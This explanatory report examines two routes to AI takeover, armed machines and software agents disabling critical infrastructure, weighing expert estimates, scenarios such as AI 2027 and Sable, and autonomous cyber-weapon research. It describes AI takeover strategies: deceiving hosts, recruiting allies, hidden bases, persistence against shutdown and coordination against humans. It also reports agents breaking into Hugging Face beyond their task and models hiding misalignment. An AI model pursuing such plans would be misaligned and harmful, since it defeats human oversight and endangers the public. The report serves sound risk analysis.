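# AI takeover by armed machines or by disabling critical infrastructure: the scenarios, the arguments and the defences

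## What the two scenarios say, and what would count as unrecoverable

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. This report covers two of the many routes that researchers have proposed to takeover or other disasters on the same scale. In the armed scenario, AI systems defeat human societies with weapons, drones and robots. In the infrastructure scenario, software agents disable power, water, communications and finance so badly that society cannot rebuild them. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) traces the general worry about takeover to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people.

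AI takeover became a subject of ordinary politics in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a figure above 10%, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Amodei thought this botnet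 might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But the investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, and President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) also describes the Kill Switch Act, a House of Representatives bill that would make the largest AI firms build a way to disable their systems quickly.

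Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press list, covers nuclear war, engineered disease, a runaway system with the wrong goal and a takeover of the internet that reaches power grids and water systems. It also quotes Coxon admitting that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". That is a weakness in the public case, and people in the field had already noticed it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complained that writers mostly describe extinction risk vaguely and seldom trace the steps from today's systems to the harm.

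### The terms and the two routes

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools or machines, such as a program that writes code, runs it, looks at the result and tries again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. A misaligned AI is a system whose aims differ from those its developers or users intended. Such a system need not be malicious. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an advanced AI told to make as many paper clips as possible converts the whole Earth into paper clip factories, because its goal has no limit.

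A rogue agent is an AI agent acting outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. News reports use the phrase more loosely. Veiga says an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task. That definition covers episodes such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were working on a test that people had set.

Critical infrastructure means the systems daily life depends on, including electricity, water, fuel, communications, finance and transport. Much of it runs on industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. An intruder in a water utility's control system can shut off the water, while one in its billing office can steal data and stop invoices.

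In the armed route, AI systems gain control of machines that can kill or coerce. They might take over weapons that armies already own, direct factories to build new ones, or be given command by governments that want faster decisions than officers can make. They would then have to defeat the remaining human forces and keep control afterwards. To keep control, they would need self-sufficiency, meaning the ability to power, repair and replace their own hardware without human labour. Without it, they would depend on the people they had defeated for electricity, fuel, spare parts and ammunition.

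In the infrastructure scenario, software agents could act without an army. They would enter the networks of utilities, banks and telephone companies and switch off or damage enough critical systems at once that the failures spread. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, names electrical grids, water, transport and financial institutions as the likely targets, and notes that a small water utility can take years to patch its software, while a company like Google would be much quicker. Most deaths would come later and indirectly, from thirst, cold, hunger and untreated illness, so the outcome depends on how long the services stay down.

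### Five outcomes that people confuse

One problem with the September debate is that people use "doom" to mean different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Five outcomes are worth distinguishing.

| Outcome | What happens | What people still have |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Essential services fail and then return | Nearly everything |
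| Mass-casualty disaster | A million people or more die | Usually, the means to rebuild |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Essential services fail and survivors cannot rebuild an industrial society | Their lives, without the means to rebuild |
| AI takeover | AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back | Possibly their lives, comfort and working industry |
| Extinction | The last human dies | Nothing |

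The table lists outcomes in order of severity, but each can occur without the next. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights, took some financial companies offline and disrupted hospitals around the world, but it was still only a disruption. The episode is good evidence that a single fault can spread very widely, but poor evidence about how severe the damage can be, since the affected organisations got their computers back. Mass death does not imply collapse either. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, yet the countries it ruined rebuilt their industries within a generation.

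The two scenarios differ at the step from collapse to takeover. AI systems depend on the same grid as people do, so agents that permanently disabled it would also shut down the data centres they run on, unless they had already secured their own power supply. The infrastructure scenario can therefore end with nobody in control.

Takeover need not involve any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (8 October 2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost influence over where civilisation goes, perhaps because they handed over one decision after another. Extinction would require more than wrecking every global institution, because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Something would still have to kill the survivors, and Vermeer argues in *Could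 AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay that draws on a RAND study, that this would not be easy.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate how long a collapse lasts from whether people can reverse it. Societies might stay poor and disorganised for centuries and still recover, so failing to recover by a given date does not prove that the collapse is permanent. A large death toll does not prove it either, because two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one destroys knowledge, coordination and the capacity to rebuild while the other spares them. Someone who predicts an unrecoverable collapse therefore has to explain what would permanently prevent rebuilding, not just list the damage.

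Their own standard is a "viable human civilizational future", which need not resemble present institutions or technology. That is hard to check. The narrower standard of an industrial society is more practical. Under it, the collapse is recoverable if the survivors could use the skills, fuel and spare parts left to them to restart enough industry to make replacement parts, however terrible the years in between.

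### Five conditions and their arithmetic

The armed route and the infrastructure route look unlike each other, but both need the same five things to happen.

1. **A reason to attack.** An AI system has aims that an attack would serve, or a person orders one, or an accident sets one off.
2. **Access.** The attacker reaches the weapons, factories or control systems in question. A system may excel at mathematics and science and have little influence outside the setting where people use it.
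3. **Enough destructive capacity.** The attack does damage on the scale of a society, and more than a city or a company.
4. **Persistence against defenders.** The attacker keeps going while people disconnect, repair, shoot back and switch things off.
5. **A failure of recovery.** Those who survive can neither restore essential services nor regain control.

People disagree about each of these. On persistence, for example, Ortutay quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks an agent could rent or steal computing power elsewhere until its makers "can't unplug" it. The computer scientist John Thickstun replies that the best models need massive data centres, and that few places could host an escaped copy.

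Sienicki and Sienicki work with a similar set of properties (capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence) and warn against treating it as a checklist for every catastrophe. A single act with lasting effects, for instance, would need very little persistence. They also object to any universal formula that multiplies such factors together. The objection is sound as far as it goes. It does not touch the ordinary rule for a sequence of defined events, which says that the probability of the whole is the product of the conditional probabilities:

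P(all five) = P(reason) × P(access | reason) × P(capacity | reason, access) × P(persistence | the first three) × P(no recovery | the first four)

The bar means "given that". With invented numbers, five steps at 50% each give about 3%, and five steps at 90% each give about 59%. Nobody has measured any of the five probabilities, so these figures show only how sensitive the result is to the estimates. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore disagree about whether the whole scenario is unlikely or more likely than not.

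An easy mistake is to estimate each step in isolation and then multiply. The result will be much too low if one very capable system could find the way in, do the damage, dodge the defenders and obstruct the repairs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker is an extremely capable system, for which every step is 90% likely to succeed, and an 80% chance that it is a mediocre one, for which every step is 40% likely to succeed. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives the same 3% as before. The correct answer is about 13%, because success at the early steps is evidence that the attacker is the capable one. The conditional probabilities therefore rise from 50% at the first step to 58%, 68%, 77% and 83% at the later ones.

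The toy example leaves out defenders' use of capable AI, which lowers the probability of the later steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the risk from one route only, so an estimate of total AI risk would have to add the other routes without counting any outcome twice.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a shorter formula that isolates the last condition. The probability of a catastrophe leading to permanent disaster equals the probability of the catastrophe times one minus Q, where Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint once the catastrophe has happened. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance and Q were 95%, the probability of permanent disaster by this route would be 0.5%. Raising Q to 99% would cut it to 0.1% without preventing any attacks, which is the basic argument for resilience. A gradual takeover with no catastrophe needs a separate term.

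### What experts estimate

The best-known figures are personal estimates, which insiders call p(doom). Axios collects several: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Musk, 10% to 25% from Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton has said that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess, which applies to his own number too. The figures also measure different things. Coxon's 10% is for extinction within ten years, while Amodei's range is for "a catastrophic outcome".

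Organised forecasts are lower, at least for extinction. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. The gap between that and Coxon's figure is larger than it looks, because a steady 10% per decade would compound to more than half by 2100, though Coxon does not claim a constant rate.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) include the tournament result in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They also ran the largest recent exercise of a different kind, asking 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts spread their probabilities for the next five years across a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for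 example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result. It put the chance at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, and at 16.6% for competitive racing between developers or states. With pragmatic safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

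These numbers are striking but easy to misuse. The threshold for a catastrophe is far below any permanent outcome, so Amodei's botnet, at hundreds of billions of dollars, would qualify even if nobody died. The categories also overlap, so readers cannot add the figures together. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average and does not measure how often such panels are right.

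The risk categories also don't match the two scenarios. An AI-directed war or a blackout could fall under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, or under both, depending on whether a human intended it. The severity scale stops at "catastrophic", so the reported figures don't cover Q, the chance of recovery. The answers predate the incidents of July 2026, as does the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. The report found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

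## The case that AI systems could defeat humanity by force

A p(doom) figure combines the questions of whether AI systems would ever turn on people and whether they would win. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed only the second in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AI systems with human-like research and planning skills have, for some odd reason, all set out to overthrow humanity, and concludes that they could kill, enslave or contain everyone. He thinks anyone who accepts this should be worried even before hearing a theory of why an AI would attack, because very few things could end civilisation even if they "tried".

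The philosopher Leonard Dung relies on a similar claim in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. The first of his four premises is that by 2100 people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and he supports it with the speed of AI progress. Fast progress is a reason to expect very capable systems, but it doesn't explain how they would beat an army, a question Karnofsky tried to answer.

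### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without being far more capable than people. In his main argument, each AI can do no more than a skilled person working remotely from a computer, and the threat comes from the number of copies. He also takes seriously the scenario imagined by earlier writers, above all Bostrom, in which a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, invents new weapons and outwits everybody.

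Training a large model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumes that such a system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation that went into training could then pay for

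10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, that is 300 million copies working at once. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so the AI workforce would be about 6% of the human one, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces with their reserves.

Both inputs are estimates. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training run, the 300 million copies would shrink to 30 million. He notes that using all of her central estimates would raise the total, because training would also take more computation, but human-level AI would then arrive later. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, that one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate,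 running Karnofsky's 300 million copies for a year would take about 80 million such chips. The leading company in *AI 2027* starts with the equivalent of 2.5 million, enough to run about 10 million copies.

Karnofsky treats the first year's number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the same chips. Each gain would make the next one easier, and the population might reach billions. The copies could also work faster than people. At one point in *AI 2027*, the company runs 300,000 copies of a model at 60 times human speed, which gives them the working hours of 18 million people.

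Even so, headcount is a poor measure of military strength. Ten million remote workers can design weapons, trade shares, write persuasive letters and break into computers, but they can't physically hold territory.

### Money, helpers and a headquarters

Karnofsky grants that people could hinder the AIs by switching off their servers. If everyone could see that the AIs were trying to win, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers, do research and build military equipment without interference.

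He suggests several ways to get one. Human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. The AIs might recruit these allies by deception or threats, or by honestly promising to treat them well after an AI victory, and could supply them with inventions and ways of making money. The authorities would struggle to spot the danger, since on paper the property would belong to people. The AIs could also stay where they are and deceive the company that hosts them into believing the servers are doing profitable work. AIs that already operate drones and other weapons might defend some territory or strike a deal with a government.

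From then on the headquarters could grow. Karnofsky compares it to a small country that larger ones hesitate to attack because it could hurt them. Meanwhile, AIs elsewhere in the economy would mostly behave well, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated uprisings that are bound to fail. Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because it would leave a great deal of computing power in other hands. Carl Shulman, who advised him on the essay, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could make money and keep copying itself with little competition.

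Karnofsky calls these details speculative and offers them as examples. The early steps are easy to believe, because criminals already rent servers under false names and buy property through front companies. A secret arms industry is much harder to believe, because factories need land, electricity, deliveries and workers, and neighbours and tax inspectors notice them. The argument is far stronger if the AIs can build their weapons openly, with a government's approval, and later writers mostly describe that scenario.

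### Ordinary weapons and the fall of the Aztecs

In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer using the name Roko argues that an AI could defeat humanity without nanotechnology or other exotic inventions. Roko thinks fairly straightforward advances in drones, robots, cyberweapons and biological weapons would be enough, provided that better strategists than any human directed them. The post replies to sceptics such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who saw too many gaps in the account of how a training run leads to everyone's death. Its title refers to Skynet, the AI that fights humans in the *Terminator* films, and Stuxnet, a real computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges while the technicians' screens showed false readings.

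In Roko's story, an AI quietly gains control of the company that runs it by giving advice too good to ignore. It then spreads into rival laboratories in the United States and China, or makes a deal with the AI systems there. Industries and armies adopt its robots because those who refuse fall behind. Eventually people know what is going on only through information the AI supplies, and it attacks. Roko thinks the choice of weapon matters little, and that the hard part is automating the economy beforehand so that it keeps running without human labour.

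One reader raised an objection that deserves more attention than it got. If the AI wins by using robot factories, killer drones and laboratories, governments could regulate those uses and leave intelligence itself alone. Roko would presumably answer that competition stops anyone from holding back, but that is a claim about politics, and it would not follow from the existence of a superhuman strategist.

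Roko's main historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Roko says that the conquistadors fought ordinary battles and sieges, and that a few large advantages (steel, gunpowder and resistance to disease) were enough to topple a delicate political order.

The history supports part of this. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, who could not have taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, alone. Most of the army that took it in 1521 was indigenous. Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, had allied with Cortés before he first entered the city, and it sheltered the Spaniards after the Aztecs drove them out in 1520. Similarly, the defence officials in Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do in partnership with America's adversaries.

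Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, without any plan by the Spaniards, and killed a large part of its people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, before the final siege began. The parallel with AI holds in that machines would be even safer from an epidemic than Cortés's men were. But the epidemic also weakens Roko's thesis, because if disease was a major reason for the Spanish victory, the conquest is poor evidence that strategy and ordinary arms are enough to win.

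The parallel fails because Cortés drew ships, horses and reinforcements from Cuba and Spain, where no Aztec could reach them, while an AI's chips and power stations stand in the territory of the people it would be fighting. The conquest is also only one case, and Roko picked it because the smaller side won. Pánfilo de Narváez had the same steel and gunpowder when he led about 300 Spaniards inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four of them survived.

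### From a misaligned model to a human defeat

*AI 2027* has two endings, and everybody dies in one of them. Staff at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, discover that their model Agent-4 has been lying about its research. China is only a few months behind, and the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it decides against one because people could probably still shut it down. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that people also still lead in physical force, including nuclear weapons.

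In 2028 Agent-5 convinces US commanders that China is using AI to develop drones, robots, missiles and plans for a nuclear first strike, and promises weapons to counter them within months. The generals are reluctant to take people out of the decisions but agree. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments waive their rules in special zones where the AIs direct the construction of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace and design a joint successor, which both governments accept as a neutral guardian, though it serves only the AIs. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

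*AI 2027* is one of the best-known stories of a robot takeover, but robots do much less fighting in it than its reputation suggests. They mainly build and work, so that the AI can eventually do without people. In *Domination*, the writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick uses the term "Skynet fallacy" for the idea that an AI would manufacture humanoid soldiers when simpler and cheaper methods exist. *AI 2027* avoids that mistake, but it relies on disease for most of the killing, so the story is only as believable as that step.

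*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a story about an AI named Sable. The video makers AI in Context filmed a version of the story and quote the original at length in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the two. Sable runs on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and does thinking that would take a person at least 14,000 years. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, but holds back to avoid attention. Copies of Sable later break into the company that made it and tamper with a smaller model before its release. Sable also builds an obedient specialist in biomedicine, and later in the story a pandemic comes in several waves.

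AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to work at first through people they pay or blackmail. Control over critical infrastructure would give the AIs leverage, and robots and other complex machinery would eventually give them a physical presence of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could think faster, never rest and copy itself almost at once, whereas an adult human takes about 20 years to produce.

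Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence doesn't depend on the details of Sable's path. In an online supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they call that path one arbitrary route among many to the same end, and say that any exact guess is likely to be wrong. They compare this to chess, where anyone can predict that the program Stockfish will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves.

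The chess example assumes that both sides start with equal forces. A good player who starts a queen ahead can beat a much stronger opponent, and an AI with no army, running on servers its enemies own, starts far behind. Superior skill can make up for some of that, but nobody knows how much. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence could offset this disadvantage by inventing technologies its opponents have never heard of. If so, an AI victory depends on superintelligence, and Karnofsky's more modest claim about human-level copies needs separate support.

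### War, or a handover of the army

"Defeat by force" can mean an open war or a handover. In an open war, AI-controlled machines must defeat armies that still take orders from people. In a handover, people put AI in charge of the weapons, the factories and the flow of information, and by the time it turns on them, they have no forces left to fight it. *AI 2027* describes a handover in which December 2027 is the last month when humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, more than two years before the killing starts. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe an ordinary Tuesday on which the world passes the point where coordinated AIs could cut humanity out if they tried.

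Roko's other example, the chimpanzee, fits the handover better than the Aztecs do. Roko says that humans have killed about 80% of chimpanzees in a century without a war, through poaching, disease and habitat loss, even though human law forbids killing them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and describes people gradually losing control even to AI systems that obey their users.

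The war and handover scenarios call for different objections. Showing that drones couldn't beat the US Army in the field would answer the war scenario but not *AI 2027*, where the Army's own systems are on the AI's side. The relevant evidence for a handover is how much authority armed forces are giving to AI, and whether officers could take it back. Supporters of the handover scenario also have to explain why governments would give up control of their armies, which they guard jealously. *AI 2027* attributes the surrender to fear of China and very effective lobbying, and says the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

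The handover also makes escape less important. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a misaligned AI would probably stay in its data centre, because the risk of being caught escaping outweighs the benefits. Karnofsky's AIs need a hidden base much more than Agent-5 does, since Agent-5 can expect its owners to give it everything it wants.

### What the authors have revised

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved later, then earlier. When it was published, its authors' median forecasts for human-level AI already ranged from 2028 to 2035. A later update put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would value more than all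 its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has been advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

That is a good record for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, but it covers only the scenario's early chapters. The project has graded predictions such as AI's effect on programming speed, and there is no test so far of whether generals would hand their forces to an AI or whether two AIs would conspire. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, which matters to the military plot. The project counts this as a miss because China apparently has not done so.

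Kokotajlo remains pessimistic, and said in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on us. *AI 2040*, the new scenario from his team at the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team puts the chance of something like that deal at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens.

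Karnofsky pointed out that his numbers would be larger if human-level AI arrived later. If it arrives in 2028 rather than 2036, its makers will own less hardware and, on the same assumptions about running costs, could run fewer copies. Most changes to the Sable story have come from people retelling it. AI in Context dropped the book's more speculative elements, such as reasoning in vectors instead of words, and had Sable run as many separate copies. They suggest that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

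### No body, rival AIs and early warnings

Karnofsky answers the common objection that software has no body by asking readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming, and the AIs would be in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a small real example. @Truth_Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, asked its audience for money to hire a server and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. That shows people will give an AI money, though not that it can turn money into an army. The lack of a body is a weak reason to think AI can't do great harm, but it does suggest that AI will need human workers for a long time, and those workers can refuse, strike or talk to the police.

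The second objection is that many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He asks what happens if both sides get AI superpowers, and considers the scenario's biological attack far from certain to succeed. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power makes many horror stories about military technology less worrying. But he thinks it fails if AIs share an interest against humans and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on the strength of all the AIs against all the people.

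There is some evidence that copies of similar AI systems would cooperate, but it doesn't show that rivals would. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face. All of these agents came from one company, whereas the pact in *AI 2027* is between rivals with different goals. To enforce it, they build a successor that is certain to honour the terms, which would require them to solve the alignment problem that humans in the same story have just failed to solve. In the scenario's happier ending, OpenBrain's aligned AI is stronger than China's misaligned one and secures its cooperation by offering it resources in deep space. So even *AI 2027* accepts that rivalry can protect people if the strongest AI is on their side. The objection that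 rivalry would protect people fails only if nearly all the powerful systems are misaligned at once, which is possible, since companies copy one another's training methods.

Smaller incidents might not alarm people in time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the worst failures may stay hidden, because a capable AI that knows it is misaligned has a strong reason to hide this until hiding it no longer matters. His own scenario includes an obvious warning, when OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying and the news leaks. The public is furious, but the committee carries on after some quick fixes make the symptoms disappear. Events since then have been a little more encouraging. In September 2026 the laboratories endorsed a slower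 pace. But endorsements are easy to make, and a laboratory that acts on a warning loses ground to any rival that ignores it.

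## The case that software agents could cripple critical infrastructure

An attack through computer networks requires neither factories to build a robot army nor generals who agree to hand over the armed forces. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes one of the most detailed arguments that such an attack could become a catastrophe. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, write about autonomous cyber-weapons, which are military AI agents that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. They criticise AI safety researchers for describing loss of control too vaguely, and ethicists who study military AI for worrying about killer robots and overlooking software.

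### A weapon without a supply line

Dubber and Lazar compare a single armed robot that escapes its operators to an industrial accident, because it still needs fuel, ammunition and repairs and stops when these run out. Software, they argue, needs none of these supplies and can copy itself. They concede that a lone model in one data centre would be as fragile as one robot. But once copies have spread to many countries, seizing a server or cutting a cable removes only a few of them.

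Software also needs electricity, working chips and a network connection, but the victims of an attack provide them. This makes the attack cheap to sustain, except where it causes a blackout that cuts the software's own power.

Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why anyone would build such a weapon and aim it at infrastructure. The first is coercion. States already use cyber-weapons to threaten one another's essential services, because the prospect of civilian deaths puts pressure on a government. The second is automatic retaliation. Cold War strategists discussed a "dead hand", a system that would automatically launch nuclear missiles if an enemy killed the country's leaders. A "cyber dead hand" would strike the enemy's infrastructure if the government had fallen or lost its access to the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect it to appeal most to smaller states that can't afford a nuclear arsenal.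 They also expect an arms race to push states into using these weapons before testing them properly.

The coercion motive is more convincing than the dead hand. Dubber and Lazar themselves argue that a treaty banning such weapons would be hard to verify, because a state that reveals a cyber-weapon also reveals the flaws it exploits, which its rivals can then fix. A deterrent has the same problem, because it works only if the enemy knows about it, and a government that proves it has one helps the enemy to disarm it.

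The weapon might escape during a deployment that goes wrong, or break out of the laboratory before anyone deploys it. The NotPetya malware is a precedent for the first. Russian military intelligence released it against Ukraine in 2017, and it spread beyond it to companies around the world. NotPetya exploited a software flaw with a tool that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use until a group called the Shadow Brokers published it. But NotPetya could not adapt, and its victims recovered. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days.

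Dubber and Lazar think an AI version would be much harder to remove. They imagine a model split into pieces that run on machines in different countries, with several copies of each piece. If defenders cleaned some of the machines, the rest would reroute around them and install new pieces elsewhere. Removing it completely could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They admit that slow and unreliable links between distant machines would limit the system, but call this an engineering problem that a well-funded state might solve within a few years.

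They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of what they call "catastrophic". That disaster killed more than 200,000 people, and the countries it struck rebuilt. Their argument could therefore be entirely correct even if an unrecoverable collapse never happens.

### The weakest link in 2025, and since

To show that the weapon is feasible, Dubber and Lazar go through the "Cyber Kill Chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares a means of entry, delivers it, gets in, secures a lasting foothold, sets up a channel for commands and finally carries out the aim of the attack. They found AI tools that could already handle each of the first six stages with little or no human help.

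They called autonomous decision-making at the last stage "the weakest link". AI systems had done well in hacking contests, but real networks are messier than contests. They described the planner that would coordinate all the specialised tools as a technical possibility rather than a fact, and there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete weapon of this kind.

That was in June 2025, and the link is now much stronger. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed later that year. The attackers had tricked the company's coding agent into doing 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only four to six important decisions per campaign. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they picked the target themselves and used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to reach part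 of its production systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Neither case involved physical equipment. To damage a pumping station, an agent would need to know about pumps as well as computers, and little of the evidence Dubber and Lazar cite bears on that. Even their worked example is an attack on an electoral commission's records, which the weapon plans and carries out by itself after a single order from a state. Human hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine, but an agent that can steal files can't necessarily do the same.

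### Why superintelligence may be unnecessary

Yudkowsky and Soares's story depends on an AI that can outthink everybody, but Dubber and Lazar's requires only a competent AI hacker that can be copied. Dubber and Lazar expect states to face this problem long before anyone builds a superintelligence. They point out that computers exchange messages in fixed formats with labelled parts, so an agent on a network has much less to interpret than a robot on a battlefield. Even quite simple software has already done great damage on networks. The 2017 worms NotPetya and WannaCry were each a few hundred kilobytes long and together caused more than $14 billion in losses.

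Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested how far a worm they built could spread when a weak AI model chose its attacks. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. They released the worm fifteen times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time without intervening. On average, it gained full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20.

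It did this even though 56% of its break-in attempts failed, mostly because it wrote faulty code. When one copy failed, another could try again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 97% of the time. The worm did worse than that because every copy failed against some machines, so repetition only partly makes up for a lack of skill. The test also favoured the attacker. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, any machine could reach any other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall.

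Real infrastructure is better protected than this, but not always by much. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that attackers have a lasting advantage over power and water systems because of "patch lag". Chrome gets frequent updates, but a utility's software may go years or even decades without one because the plant can't stop for maintenance, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Few people outside governments now have the skill to exploit this, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to spread that skill widely. Some of the equipment at risk, such as large transformers, can take years to replace.

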